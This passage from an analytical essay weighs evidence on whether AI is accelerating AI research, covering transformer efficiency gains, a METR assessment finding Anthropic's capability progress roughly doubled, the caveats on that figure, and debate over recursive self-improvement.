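At first glance this looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than Hanson's, but the transformer's advantage grew gradually. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times for the computing budgets of 2017, when researchers introduced the design, and it increased as budgets rose roughly fourfold a year. A large insight can therefore look like steady progress for years. They also found that at very small budgets, better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

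The transformer made extra computing more valuable, and much of its benefit came only after companies had bought more chips. This counts against the hope that better ideas will replace computing power. If future insights are similar, a shortage of chips would hold back progress in software as well. An AI with a fixed supply of chips would instead need ideas that give their full benefit at its present scale. Erdil's doubts about rapid progress with a fixed supply of chips fit this evidence fairly well.

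However, the shares depend on the same long extrapolations as the estimated total of 3,360, and an earlier estimate of that total was 22,000, about 6.5 times larger. The difference could come from the kind of small innovations that Hanson emphasises, or from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test and which Patel and Han considered more important than better designs. The experiments also leave out methods developed after 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the later shift to models that reason at length was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training computation, though such models cost more to run.

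### Faster research at Anthropic

The best recent evidence about AI speeding up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Its researchers had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores the figure was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

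METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If the total speed-up is twofold and the causes add together, Anthropic would have been about 1.2 times as fast without using AI.

So far this looks mostly like extra labour. People still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, staff using the company's best internal model said that AI made them around 12 times as productive on average. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a twelvefold speed-up on 55% of the work and none on the rest would make the whole process only twice as fast. As in Yudkowsky's point about Engelbart, much depends on what share of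 the work the tool improves.

The assessment can't rule out that AI, or people working with it, also found some large new idea. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what was driving the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". This weakens Hanson's case in one respect. He thought powerful techniques rarely stay secret within one project for long, but at least one leading company is now trying to keep its techniques secret. Nobody outside the company knows whether they are large insights or many small ones.

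The twofold figure also depends on the scale, because it treats equal distances on the index as equal amounts of progress, an assumption Ord questions for chess ratings. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also underestimate the effect if AI takes over more of the research.

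A doubled rate of progress could be the start of an explosion, but it could also be a single speed-up that lasts. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this. Ord argues that no set of measurements over a limited period can show whether an explosion has begun without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. If a capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued for a year, it would grow about 310-fold and still not be heading towards a singularity.

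Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report how long each cycle of improvement takes. The assessment of Anthropic provides a little of this information. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, in August to September, and in September to October. The gaps are only a month or two, but the dates alone don't show how much each model helped to build the next.
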